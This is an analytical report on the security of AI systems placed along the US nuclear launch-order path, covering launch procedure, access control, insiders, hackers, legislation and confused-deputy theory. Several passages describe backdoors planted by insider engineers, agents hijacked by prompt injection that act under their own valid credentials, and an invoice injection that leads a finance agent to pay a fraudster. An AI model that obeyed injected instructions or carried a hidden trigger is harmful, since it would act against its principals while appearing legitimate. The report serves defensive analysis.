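# Security of AI systems with launch-relevant authority: insiders, hackers and the limits of access control

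## Launch authority, access control and the three attackers

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures and equipment that warn a country's leaders of an attack and carry their orders to its nuclear forces. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) estimates that NC3 in the United States includes about 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. NC3 has to deliver genuine orders quickly and stop false ones every time.

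AI affects both halves of that job. A state that places an AI system along the path of a launch order gives it some launch-relevant authority, meaning the power to start, approve, pass on or materially shape an order to use a nuclear weapon. The system then becomes a new target for anyone who wants a launch without a proper order. How much harm an attacker could do through it depends a good deal on where along the path it sits.

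### A US launch order, step by step

The procedure exists mainly for a surprise missile attack, in which case it begins with a warning. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, traces the sequence from that warning to the launch crews. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a missile launch almost at once, and ground radars can track the missiles about ten minutes into their flight. According to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, two independent sources that work on different physical principles make the assessment more credible. Officers at three command centres (the air-defence command in Colorado, Strategic Command in Nebraska and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon) judge how confident they are and bring in more senior people until they reach the President. In an apparent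 massive surprise attack, they would probably call the President immediately.

Missiles from Russia would take around 30 minutes to arrive, and missiles from a submarine near the coast perhaps half that. The Congressional Research Service reports that some analysts think the President would have less than ten minutes to decide, after allowing for warning and transmission. In *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, Blair (2018) wrote that in some situations the President would get a briefing of as little as 30 seconds, then have six minutes or less to choose.

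The President can order a launch without anyone's agreement. Advisers can argue, but neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order. A military aide always stays close by with the "football", a briefcase of prepared strike options. The President may pick one of them, ask planners for something else or wait. Public sources differ on what the briefcase holds. Knight-Boyle lists secure communications equipment among its contents, while Blair's article describes war plans and no communications gear.

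To give the order, the President reads a code from a card known as the "biscuit". The code confirms that the speaker is the President but does not fire the missiles. The command centre then takes a minute or two to turn the order into an Emergency Action Message, which is reportedly about 150 characters long. It contains the strike plan, the launch time, codes that let the crews check that it is genuine, and codes that unlock the weapons.

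The crews open a safe and compare the codes inside with those they have received. On a submarine, four people reportedly have to take part in a launch, and the missiles would be ready about 15 minutes after the order. Each land-based launch crew has two officers. The National Park Service describes the commander calling out the code letter by letter while the deputy verifies and repeats it. The two then turn their keys together. The keys are 12 feet apart so that one person cannot turn both, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Launching Missiles*. A second launch centre or an airborne command post must also concur. Land-based missiles can leave their silos as little as two minutes after the order arrives, and nobody can call them back.

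If a President wanted to strike when no attack was under way, the same steps would follow, but without the deadline. C. Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that his first question would have been why the President was waking him to ask about nuclear weapons. Blair wrote that submarines would surface to confirm an order that arrived without an earlier rise in alert. People's surprise at an unexpected order may therefore be as useful a safeguard as the codes.

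### Where an AI could sit

Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, expect AI to enter nuclear command and control mainly through warning and decision support, with targeting next. They also see a role for it in moving messages through a network under attack. Execution and automatic retaliation would go much further, into what Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, call "autonomous" command and control, in which a system carries out operations without human input.

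| Position | What the AI would do | Its power over an order |
|---|---|---|
| Warning and decision support | Merge sensor data and intelligence, estimate whether an attack is real, set out options | Shapes the order, wherever leaders rely on the output and cannot check it in time |
| Targeting | Update target lists and rebuild strike options during a crisis | Shapes the order, because it affects what a chosen option will hit |
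| Message routing | Find a working path for orders through a damaged or jammed network | Passes the order on, and so could delay or lose it; forging one would also take the codes |
| Execution | Check the order and operate launch equipment in place of a crew | Carries the order out, or declines to |
| Automatic retaliation | Order or fire a strike when sensors report an attack | Starts and approves the order |

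A government could promise never to fill the last two rows and still leave launch-relevant authority in software, as Shanahan (2025) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, found no evidence that any nuclear state intends to put AI directly into its NC3 systems, and worries more about indirect routes. An error in one model can pass into the next and grow. People under stress tend to trust a machine's output too readily, which psychologists call automation bias. And AI in neighbouring systems, such as conventional surveillance or intelligence analysis, can influence the information that reaches a leader who doesn't know AI was involved.

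Saltini and colleagues give a simplified chain of how this could go wrong. Sensors report a launch, decision-support software assesses the threat, and targeting software reorders the response options to match. Suppose the report is false and the later stages make it look more credible. The President has a few minutes and chooses an option. The biscuit is genuine, the message is in order, the codes match and the crews turn their keys. Every check has worked, because the checks verify where the order came from, not whether the attack was real. A system with no power to launch can therefore still cause a launch. A false warning also removes the surprise that would have made Kehler ask questions.

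AI could also weaken an existing safeguard. The two kinds of sensor protect against error because a fault in one should not appear in the other. Saltini and colleagues expect AI to reduce false alarms by fusing readings from several sensors, and it may well do that. But if a single model does the fusing, its faults affect both streams, and the sensors' independence does not protect against them. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event defeats several safeguards at once.

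Officials can also be slow to withdraw a false alarm. In 2018 an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency pushed the wrong button and sent residents a warning of an incoming ballistic missile. Knight-Boyle notes that the agency took 18 minutes to correct it by email and 38 minutes to correct it by text message. Military sensors had shown nothing and the alert never came near the launch path, so the episode is weak evidence about NC3 itself. But this ordinary correction took longer than a President might have to decide whether to launch.

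Plenty of AI work in the nuclear field would carry no launch-relevant authority. For example, Shanahan sees clear value at minimal risk in using AI for warhead design and weapon safety. The word "materially" is the hard part of the definition to apply. A workable test is whether a false output could change the launch order before anyone had time to notice the error. By that test, a program that sorts satellite images for a yearly review has no such authority, but it would if it fed a live warning conference.

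### The vocabulary of access control

Computer security has a few terms for who may do what, and most have counterparts in the launch procedure.

A credential is what a person or program presents to prove its identity, such as a hotel key card. Authentication means checking who or what is making a request, as a border officer does by comparing a traveller's face with a passport photograph. Authorisation means deciding whether that person or program may do what it asks, as when a bank clerk who knows a customer refuses to let her withdraw money from her neighbour's account.

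In the launch procedure, the command centre authenticates the President by a credential, the card known as the biscuit. Only the President can authorise a launch, and that authority comes from the office rather than the card, which can be lost. After the attempt on Ronald Reagan's life in 1981, hospital staff threw away his clothes with the card in them, and the FBI recovered it from a hospital bin.

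Launch crews authenticate an order using the sealed codes in their safe, and do not see the President's authentication card, the "biscuit". Blair points out that when the codes match, the crews assume that the order came from the President, although the command centres hold those codes. Strictly speaking, the crews have authenticated only the command centre, and they trust it to be passing on the President's order. If an AI system composed orders there, the crews would be trusting the AI in the same way.

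Least privilege means giving each person or program only the access its task needs, for only as long as needed. A house-sitter, for example, gets the front-door key for two weeks but not the combination to the safe. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence-policy magazine, describes how the rule applies to missile launches. Crews hold the keys for all their missiles, but when the President picks a limited strike option, the launch message contains an unlock code for only the chosen missiles, so the crews cannot arm the others.

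Multi-party authorisation is a rule that an action needs approval from two or more separate parties, like a charity's cheque that needs two signatures. Paired launch keys are the obvious example, and the military applies a broader two-person rule to all work on the weapons. But one person can decide to launch, even though it takes several people to carry out the launch.

### Three attackers

An *outsider with stolen credentials* has no right to be in the system and gets in by posing as someone who does. This is a failure of authentication, so better authentication helps. The older American equipment had a crude protection against such people because most of it was not connected to the internet. Knight-Boyle expects cyber vulnerability to grow as modern equipment replaces it, and Cortino and Murphy note that the new communications will rely on internet-like networks. In 2018 Blair warned that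 intruders might generate false presidential commands with false authentication. One reform he discussed, requiring the defence secretary to confirm that a first-use order came from the President, was partly a response to that danger.

A *hostile insider* has legitimate access and uses it to do harm. Better authentication doesn't stop this attacker, because the insider's identity is genuine, so other defences are needed, such as screening. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* lists the screening for people who will work with nuclear weapons: a security investigation, a medical evaluation, a review of their personnel file and an interview, with further evaluations for as long as they hold the post. An insider can also misuse access without being a traitor. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, counts it as unauthorised use when a commander fires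 without asking because enemy troops are about to overrun the position. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War* traces the President's sole authority partly to the fear that rogue commanders would otherwise make the decision.

AI would increase the number of insiders who could influence a launch. An engineer who trains, updates or configures a model holds no launch key, but can change what the people with the keys see on their screens. The engineer might plant a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, and leave the job years before the trigger appears.

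The *hijacked or defective agent* is already inside the system. An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions through software tools, and it needs its own credentials to do its work. An attacker can hijack it without obtaining those credentials, for instance by prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material the model reads so that it obeys them. The agent then pursues the attacker's ends under its own valid identity. A defective agent does something similar without an attacker, because its training went wrong. Both look like normal use to an access-control system, because a known program is using its own credential to request something it has permission to do.

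Methods for screening people only partly apply to models, because interviews and medical evaluations have no direct counterpart. A model may also fill more than one role. An unreliable officer whom screeners miss occupies one job, whereas a fault they miss in a model used for warning, targeting and message handling would be present in all three. Shanahan adds that enforcing prohibitions on advanced AI agents will be far harder than directing them toward particular tasks.

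In practice, these categories would overlap. An outsider may find it easier to hijack an agent than to steal a password, and an insider may do the hijacking for the outsider. The distinction is still useful because the defences differ. Credentials guard against impostors. The remaining defences against a person or AI system with legitimate access are to limit what it can do and to require agreement from someone it cannot fool or control.

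### Always and never

Nuclear forces cannot answer all three attackers simply by adding more locks, because they work under the always/never requirement, which means that the weapons must always work when the President properly orders their use and must never go off otherwise. Arceneaux, drawing on the political scientist Peter Feaver, argues that every nuclear state faces a trade-off here, and that attempts to make an arsenal safer and more secure very likely make it less reliable. Leaders can delegate the ability to fire to lower commanders in advance, which speeds up a response and removes layers of authorisation, or they can keep close control, which guards against unwanted use but slows the response and leaves the arsenal more exposed to a strike that kills the leadership first.

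*Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) examines an internal instruction that Strategic Command released under freedom-of-information law. The instruction defines the reliability of command procedures as the probability that crews will receive a valid message and do everything necessary to commit a weapon. The time allowed runs from transmission to weapon release and includes decoding, authentication and unlocking the weapon, so every lock adds a step that honest people have to complete in time.

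Suppose that a check lets a genuine order through on time in 99 cases out of 100. Five such checks in a row would let it through on time in about 95 cases out of 100 if their failures were independent. Under the instruction, 99% connectivity on the radio link between airborne command posts and missile silos is fully satisfactory, and anything below 96% is unacceptable. The actual figures for crews are classified, and a radio link is not an approval step. Still, a force that worries about losing three or four points of connectivity will not welcome five new approvals that could stop or delay about 5% of genuine orders.

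The launch system shows the same preference for the "always" side elsewhere. Five crews watch over each squadron of 50 land-based missiles, and the votes of two crews are enough to launch. The loss or refusal of the other three crews, six officers in all, would not stop a valid order.

The "always" and "never" sides are not quantified equally. Hayes found that the formula for a weapon's chance of reaching its target assumes a valid, properly issued order. On the "never" side, the Department of Defense publishes limits for accidents. Before a weapon receives its enabling and arming signals, the chance of a premature detonation in normal conditions must not exceed one in a billion over its lifetime. Engineers can estimate lightning strikes and electrical faults well enough to work to such a figure, but there is no comparable failure rate for a person who chooses the time and method of an attack.

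The shorter the deadline, the more the delay from a security check matters. An extra approval that takes five minutes is ruinous for silo-based missiles under attack but trivial for a submarine that could, as Blair says, wait months for direction. Blair wanted to scrap the silo missiles and the option to launch on warning, which would have left more time for both checks and thought. Defenders of the prompt option reply that the President is free to wait, and that having both choices strengthens deterrence. Much of the appeal of AI in this setting is speed, and requiring human approval after the AI's step uses up some of the time it saved.

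### What stands in for a case

Nobody has publicly reported the takeover of an AI system with launch-relevant authority. That is only mildly reassuring, because there may be few or no such systems to take over, and governments would have strong reasons to keep quiet about an attack. Knight-Boyle, who is critical of much in the American system, judges the chance of a launch without a presidential order to be extremely low because of the locks, paired keys and codes. It is unclear whether that chance would stay low when software replaces some of the people in the chain.

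The evidence on the security of AI systems with launch-relevant authority is indirect. Security theory shows what a credential can prove, whatever it protects, but not how often failures occur. The history of nuclear custody involves the right stakes and real insiders, all of them human. Experiments on AI agents, and on the people and models that approve their actions, measure failure rates, though in offices and test environments rather than launch systems. Incidents in other fields involve real attackers and real losses, but the targets were less protected than a nuclear force would be, and only disclosed incidents are known.

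## What AI does in nuclear command today and what governments have promised

US officers say openly that they want AI in NC3, but they mostly describe what it could do and say little about what it does now. The fullest public discussion is in *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025), an account by the defence news site TWZ of a panel of Air Force and Space Force officers. Maj. Gen. Ty Neuman, then planning chief at Air Force Global Strike Command, which runs the bombers and silo-based missiles, said he "would envision" AI picking the fastest and most secure path for an order from the President to the forces that would fire. Signals in a modern network travel in many directions, and Neuman argued that no human operator could tell which links an enemy might have compromised.

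Neuman also insisted on a human in the loop, because corrupted data would spoil the AI's output and nobody would be able to tell. That person would make sure that the transmitted data is exactly right. The operator would therefore check the content of the message, which the codes already protect. But by Neuman's own argument, the operator could not check the path the message takes, which is the only thing the AI decides. An attacker who made the routing software lose a genuine order would defeat the "always" half of the always/never requirement. The lost message might also be an order to stop, which matters for bombers because they can turn back.

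Strategic Command, which plans and directs nuclear operations, has argued for using AI in planning. Gen. Anthony Cotton, its head at the time, said in October 2024 that the command was developing AI-enabled decision support tools under human direction. A month later, Cotton said that if the President asked for something outside the prepared options, he would rather promise an answer in a couple of minutes than in a couple of hours. That would save time, but it would also give planners less time to notice a mistake in a strike option. Cotton was emphatic that the command had no machine like the one in the film *WarGames*, which takes over the US arsenal, and never would.

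Adm. Richard Correll, who now heads the command, likewise said in August 2026 that AI would not replace humans for key decisions and that the country was "not where we need to be yet" in fielding new technology, according to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*. Defense Daily's *STRATCOM* reports that Correll listed AI integration among the modernisation efforts already under way. Closer to the edges of NC3, the US military already uses AI to help monitor domestic airspace and process intelligence, according to TWZ. Shanahan was worried about neighbouring systems of this kind.

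The officers on TWZ's panel did not name any working AI system on the path of a launch order, or disclose suppliers, access rights or test results. Some of that secrecy is sensible, because an attacker could use a list of such systems to choose targets. But it also prevents outsiders from knowing whether any AI now in use has launch-relevant authority. The assurance that a human will always make the decision could be true whether NC3 uses no AI or uses it at every step before the decision.

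### The promises and their wording

Congress wrote a promise of this kind into the fiscal 2025 defence authorisation act, the yearly law that sets US military policy. *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* makes it US policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", whether through how the weapons function, "the validation of communications from command authorities", or the principle that carrying out the President's decisions requires "positive human actions". Validation covers the code checks that crews make. A positive human action is something a person has to do, such as turning a key, rather than merely not stopping a machine.

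This text is better than its soft verb suggests, because it mentions authentication and calls for particular care that AI doesn't make strategic assets easier to compromise, which is the right concern about hackers. But it sets no test, puts no official in charge and attaches no penalty. It also permits AI to help validate orders as long as validation gets no weaker. A model with a backdoor could appear to meet that condition, because it would validate every order correctly until the trigger appeared. The human action the text protects comes after the President's decision, so it doesn't protect the information the President saw beforehand, and the same section praises AI for making early-warning networks more secure.

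The best-known international promise came in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and the White House announced that they had affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". It was the first time the two countries had made such a statement together. The statement does not define "control" or "decision", and it includes no way to verify compliance.

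Britain, France and the United States had made a broader commitment two years earlier. In a joint working paper for the 2022 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, they promised to keep human control and involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing" extends the commitment to warning and decision support, which the Lima wording doesn't mention. Each government decides for itself what counts as "critical". Britain's 2022 defence AI strategy promises human political control of its nuclear weapons regardless of any use of AI in its strategic systems, so it allows for some use.

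*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) lists China, France, Britain and the United States as having made commitments to limit AI and automation in NC3. Russia, the country with a history of building a partly automatic launch system, is not on the list.

### Two bans before Congress

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee added a firmer rule to its draft of the fiscal 2027 act. It would prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Members of both parties had sought such a ban in 2023. This time the Republican majority accepted language that largely follows a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons.

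Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, another Democrat, had introduced the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), numbered S. 4656, a few days before. Her bill would stop the Department of Defense from using AI for the "selection of targets for the use of a nuclear weapon", which the committee's draft would allow. The Arms Control Association notes this difference, but the two texts also differ on the launch itself, because the committee would ban AI from the *decision* to launch and Gillibrand would ban it from the *execution* of a launch. On a plain reading, the committee's draft would let software replace the crews who turn the keys, provided a human had made the decision, and Gillibrand's bill would not. Her ban doesn't mention the decision, but a separate section covers it by allowing AI to support analysis and recommendations but not to replace accountable human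 judgment in decisions on the use of force.

Gillibrand's bill also does more on security. The Secretary of Defense would designate "high-consequence" uses of AI, and a senior official would have to approve each in writing before the military could use it in operations. The official would first have to confirm that the department had tested the system (against an adversary, where feasible), planned for its compromise and given trained operators a way to override it. Companies supplying the most advanced models would have 72 hours to report stolen model files, tampering with training data or a foreign attempt to gain access through an insider. They would have seven days to report a backdoor, which seems long for a model used anywhere near launch decisions.

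The bill has gaps too. Its definition of a high-consequence use mentions anything relating to NC3, but the list of uses that the Secretary must designate includes only nuclear targeting and launch execution, which the bill bans anyway. Routing and warning software might therefore need approval only if the Secretary chose to include it. The approving official must rank at least as high as an under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. In his 2025 answers to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*, Correll identifies the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment as the manager of the whole NC3 portfolio, so the official responsible for modernising NC3 could also approve its AI. The bill also exempts AI that defends military networks and weapon systems against hackers. The exemption is reasonable, but a defensive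 agent may need wide access to the networks it protects, which makes it an attractive target for hackers.

None of this was law at the start of December 2026. The committee approved its draft by 18 votes to 9 (MeriTalk, *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*). The draft would also require a department-wide system for deploying AI agents. A Senate vote to begin debate failed on 14 July, 50 to 46 (MeriTalk, *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*). The House passed its version on 22 July by 216 to 212 (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). Democrats held the act up mainly over the war with Iran, and nuclear AI had little to do with it.

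On 3 December the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took the first procedural step towards a large funding bill that might carry the act, while the text was still under negotiation (Richman, 2026, *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*). The final version could keep the committee's ban, change it or drop it. Gillibrand introduced her ban as a stand-alone bill, which went to the Armed Services Committee.

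| Text | Standing | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1638, U.S. Congress | Law, as a statement of policy | AI that weakens weapon function, order validation or human action in carrying out a decision | Warning, targeting and routing, unless they weaken a safeguard |
| Senate committee draft, 2026 | Not passed | AI deciding to initiate a launch | Targeting, routing, warning, help with authentication, and arguably execution |
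| Gillibrand's S. 4656, U.S. Senate | In committee | AI choosing nuclear targets or executing a launch | Routing, warning and help with authentication, perhaps subject to approval |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | Political statement | Loss of human control over the decision | Everything before and after the decision |
| Britain, France and the United States, 2022 | Political statement | Loss of human control over "critical" steps | Which steps are critical |

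The last column matters more for security than the third. A hacker who wanted to cause a launch would have little reason to attack an AI that makes the decision, because no government admits to having one. The better targets are the warning software, which could mislead a President, and the authentication software that crews use to check that an order is genuine. A false warning would not violate any ban in the table, because a human would still make the decision.

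### How far to let AI in

People who want AI kept out of nuclear command altogether can point to September 1983, when a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a computer error and did not pass the warning up. A less famous case from that year is probably more relevant. Soviet officials used a computer program called VRYAN to assess the risk of an American first strike, and they fed it selective data that tended to confirm their fears. Schwartz and Horowitz cite a US intelligence review that partly blames this bias for that autumn's nuclear scare, when Soviet forces went to higher readiness during a NATO exercise. VRYAN supported decisions but could not launch anything, so a ban on automated launch decisions would not have covered it.

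Supporters of a flat prohibition also make a technical argument: there is almost no real data on nuclear war from which a model could learn. Automation bias adds to the risk, because an officer in Petrov's position may simply trust the machine. A flat prohibition is also easier to apply than a rule that depends on how much AI influence is too much. Its weakness is where it draws the boundary, because the neighbouring systems that Shanahan worried about would still feed into NC3.

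Supporters of bounded use mostly accept that a human must decide. Cox and Williams, whom Schwartz and Horowitz class as relative optimists, wrote in 2021 that there should always be a human in the loop for the targeting and use of nuclear weapons. But supporters also argue that humans on their own are not very safe either, because a person cannot take in all the sensor data that arrives in a crisis. If AI cut both false alarms and missed attacks, they argue, it would reduce the chance of a mistaken launch and the temptation for an enemy to strike first, and earlier warning would give leaders more time to think. Eurasia Review's *USSTRATCOM Commander* (2026) reports a competitive reason from Correll, that adversaries may use AI to speed up cyberattacks and targeting, and so shorten the time that commanders have.

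As far as I can tell, these two camps are divided over whether anyone can check the AI's output by another route in the time available. A commander who doubts an AI summary of which bombers are ready can telephone the base, but a President with six minutes and one fused picture of an attack has nothing to compare it with. So the case for bounded support looks good for planning, maintenance and the status of forces, but much weaker for warning. None of the American texts makes an independent check a condition of use.

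The third position is to automate retaliation. Its best-known advocates are Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who argued in 2019 that the United States might need an automated strategic response system based on AI. They reasoned that hypersonic weapons, stealthy nuclear cruise missiles and underwater nuclear drones leave so little time that a first strike could cripple NC3 before the President could order a reply. If an enemy believed this would work, deterrence would fail. In their view, a system that was certain to retaliate would deter such a strike, and if it succeeded it would never be used.

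The precedent for automating part of a launch decision is the Soviet system Perimeter, or "Dead Hand". Once someone had switched it on, it monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked whether the communications link to the leadership was still active. If the link was down, it treated the leaders as dead and passed launch authority to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker. A human still made the final decision, but with the leadership silent and the sensors indicating explosions, the officer would have had little independent basis for refusing.

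Defenders of automation can fairly say that critics should compare it with an officer given launch authority in advance, rather than with a decision by the President, because the officer is the realistic alternative if the leadership is dead. Schwartz and Horowitz note that American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated launch authority in various circumstances. Unlike a machine, an officer can go rogue because of a grievance.

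Later critics mostly reply that such systems will eventually fail. Automated flight software contributed to the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019, and in 2010 automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the stock market within minutes. The market recovered, but a nuclear strike would be irreversible. Critics also worry about hacking. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran war games with officers, officials and academics, and many players who had a cyber exploit against the opponent's NC3 used it. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of the groups with such an exploit went on to launch a nuclear attack.

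The hacking objection to automatic retaliation seems to me the strongest, and more serious than critics usually suggest. To cause a launch through a human chain of command, an attacker has to deceive someone or produce an order that passes the code checks. An automatic system launches on convincing evidence of an attack, so the locks and codes that protect the order are no defense against false evidence. The attacker need not be the enemy that the system was built to deter. Delegating launch authority to an officer carries its own insider risk, but the officer can at least hesitate before launching.

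### Why a state might delegate anyway

Another motive for automation is to make threats believable. A threat to use nuclear weapons against a nuclear-armed opponent is hard to believe because carrying it out would probably be suicidal. The economist Thomas Schelling compared such crises to a game of chicken, in which a driver who throws the steering wheel out of the car wins because the other driver can see that the first can no longer swerve. Giving a computer control of the launch would be one way for a government to show that it could not back down.

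Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea in three preregistered survey experiments in Britain. Respondents read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that Vladimir Putin had warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces. In the baseline version, the warning did not mention nuclear weapons. In another, Putin threatened to fire at least one nuclear weapon if NATO defied the warning, and he would make the final decision himself. In the automated version, he made the same threat, but an AI system would launch if Russian early-warning sensors detected the NATO action. Respondents then estimated the chance of nuclear use and said whether Britain should defy the warning.

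The first study, in September 2023, surveyed 800 members of the public. Everyone read the baseline, then about 400 read the human-controlled nuclear threat and about 400 read the automated one. Compared with human control, automation raised the perceived chance that Russia would fire by about 12 percentage points and the perceived risk of an accidental launch by more than 13. The share strongly opposed to crossing the line was 20% with automation and 10.9% without. Automation made no significant difference to how threatening Russia seemed, or to support for military spending or disarmament.

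Some of that effect may have come from the wording, since the automated version stated outright that a computer would make the final decision in Putin's place. The second study, with about 1,060 people in February 2024, dropped that sentence and its counterpart in the other version. The automated threat was still more credible, but the difference in willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

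In October 2024 Schwartz and Horowitz tested the softer wording on 117 Members of Parliament, each of whom read all the versions. The MPs' average estimate of the chance of nuclear use was 34.3% after the vague warning, 38.5% after the human-controlled threat and 39.1% after the automated one. The difference between the last two was not significant, and the MPs did not think an accident was significantly more likely under automation. But they were about 9 percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated (p ≈ 0.01), or roughly ten of the 117. On a seven-point scale, the shift was 0.18.

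Automation changed the MPs' choices but not their estimates. Schwartz and Horowitz speculate that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when they couldn't bargain with the decision-maker, or may have found it easier to justify backing down to voters. I would conclude little from a result this size in a sample of 117 people, except that the coercive advantage looks small among people who actually make policy.

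The design also favors automation by telling respondents that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on. A real government would have trouble proving that to an enemy, and might be bluffing. The experiments measure how the target of a threat reacts, so they give a reason why a leader might be tempted to delegate but don't measure how many would. Schwartz and Horowitz say they do not recommend delegation.

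An automated threat is more credible the less its owner can do to call it off. But the owner would need to be able to call it off if an insider or a hacker triggered the system. A state that wanted the full benefit of the threat would have to give up its best means of recovering from such a breach.

### What the public record can establish

Statements and bills are good evidence of what governments are willing to be held to and where they disagree. The committee chose to ban AI from launch decisions but leave out targeting, which shows that a ban is uncontroversial among American legislators for launch decisions but not for targeting. Such documents can also show that the law does not require a particular safeguard, such as an independent check on warning software.

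These promises are poor evidence of what is installed. Software can change overnight without any visible sign, and neither the Lima statement nor the 2022 working paper provides for inspection. Even if governments complied fully, we would learn little about security, because each promise concerns a system's intended role, and an attacker would change what the system does in that role. Assessing security would require test results and audits of the weapon systems themselves.

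A government's silence is even weaker evidence about which systems it has. The Soviet government did not announce Perimeter during the Cold War, and the system became widely known in the West only in the 1990s. Someone relying on official Soviet statements in 1985 would have concluded that no such system existed.

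## Why a valid credential does not prove a faithful actor

Governments say little about the AI in their nuclear systems, but outsiders can still work out how such a system could fail, because the basic theory of access control applies to any computer that several parties share. Much of that theory dates to 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. They were writing about machines that people used through typewriter terminals, but they had already identified the biggest complication, that the "intruder" may be an otherwise legitimate user.

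Several of the principles specify what an access check should do. Under *complete mediation*, the system checks every access to every object and doesn't rely on an earlier answer. Under *fail-safe defaults*, it refuses a request unless a rule permits it. *Least privilege* limits the damage when a program goes wrong. *Separation of privilege* requires a lock with two keys held by different people, so that "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to open it. One of the paper's examples is a defence system that fires a nuclear weapon only if two people both give the correct command.

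The other principles concern the security mechanism itself. Designers should keep it small and simple, base its security on secret keys rather than a secret design, make it easy to use correctly, and minimise the parts that everyone depends on.

An AI model on the path of a launch order fits badly with Saltzer and Schroeder's advice. They wanted small mechanisms because ordinary use does not reveal a flaw that opens an unwanted path, so somebody has to inspect the mechanism line by line. Nobody can do this for a large model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Avin and Amadae (2019), in *Autonomy and machine learning at the interface of nuclear weapons*, noted that developers can scrutinise a learning algorithm more closely than the behaviour it produces. Using one model for several functions also goes against Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to minimise shared parts.

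Fail-safe defaults are also awkward, because a launch system that refuses any order it cannot verify will sometimes block a genuine one, which violates the always/never requirement. Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, so a violation is a reason to review a design but doesn't prove it unsafe.

### Hardy's compiler

The best-known example of a trusted program doing harm with its own valid permissions comes from *The Confused Deputy*, a short 1988 article by the software architect Norm Hardy. Hardy tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers.

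Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can execute, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler kept usage statistics in its own directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to any file there. The same directory held the company's billing records. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave that name as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the records.

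The customer was allowed to run the compiler, and nobody had stolen a password. Hardy concluded that the compiler held authority from two sources, the customer and Tymshare, and had no way to indicate which one it was using for a given request. The code was correct when its programmers wrote it but became wrong when Tymshare added the licence, even though nobody had changed that part of the code. The same thing could happen to an AI system that passed its safety review and later received one more permission.

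The obvious fixes did not work well. The compiler could have refused to write to the billing file, but there were other sensitive files, and its programmers would have had to keep updating a list of them. Tymshare added a command that let a program specify which of two authorities it was using, but soon found that some programs needed more than two.

Hardy preferred *capabilities*, which are unforgeable tickets that both identify an object and permit its use. Under that scheme, the customer would hand the compiler a ticket for an output file. A customer without a ticket for the billing file could not hand one over, so the attack could not begin.

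### The same structure in an AI agent

Like the compiler, an AI agent that reads email and makes payments acts with its owner's authority, but some of the text it reads comes from strangers. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, point out that an inbox is both something the agent needs permission to open and a source of hostile text. They argue that each time the agent uses a tool, the system should check whether the right person delegated that specific action. Checking that the agent holds a credential does not establish this.

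Researchers use "confused deputy" in two senses, and the remedy depends on which one applies. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) uses the term for cases in which a user lacks permission for a resource but the agent has it. For example, an employee asks for everyone's salaries, and an agent with access to the personnel database supplies them. The agent should have acted with the employee's permissions instead of its own.

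*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) uses the term for an agent with legitimate authority that an attacker manipulates through injected content. The attacker may not be a user. For example, malicious instructions in an invoice can lead a finance director's agent to pay a fraudster while acting strictly within the director's permissions. Limiting the agent to its user's permissions would not prevent this. This second sense is more worrying for nuclear command, because the legitimate users there hold very high authority.

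Large language models make the problem harder, because instructions and data reach them in one stream. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains this by comparison with SQL injection. For nearly 30 years, attackers have typed database commands into web forms. Programmers learned to stop this by sending the command and the form's contents to the database separately, so that the database never treats the contents as a command.

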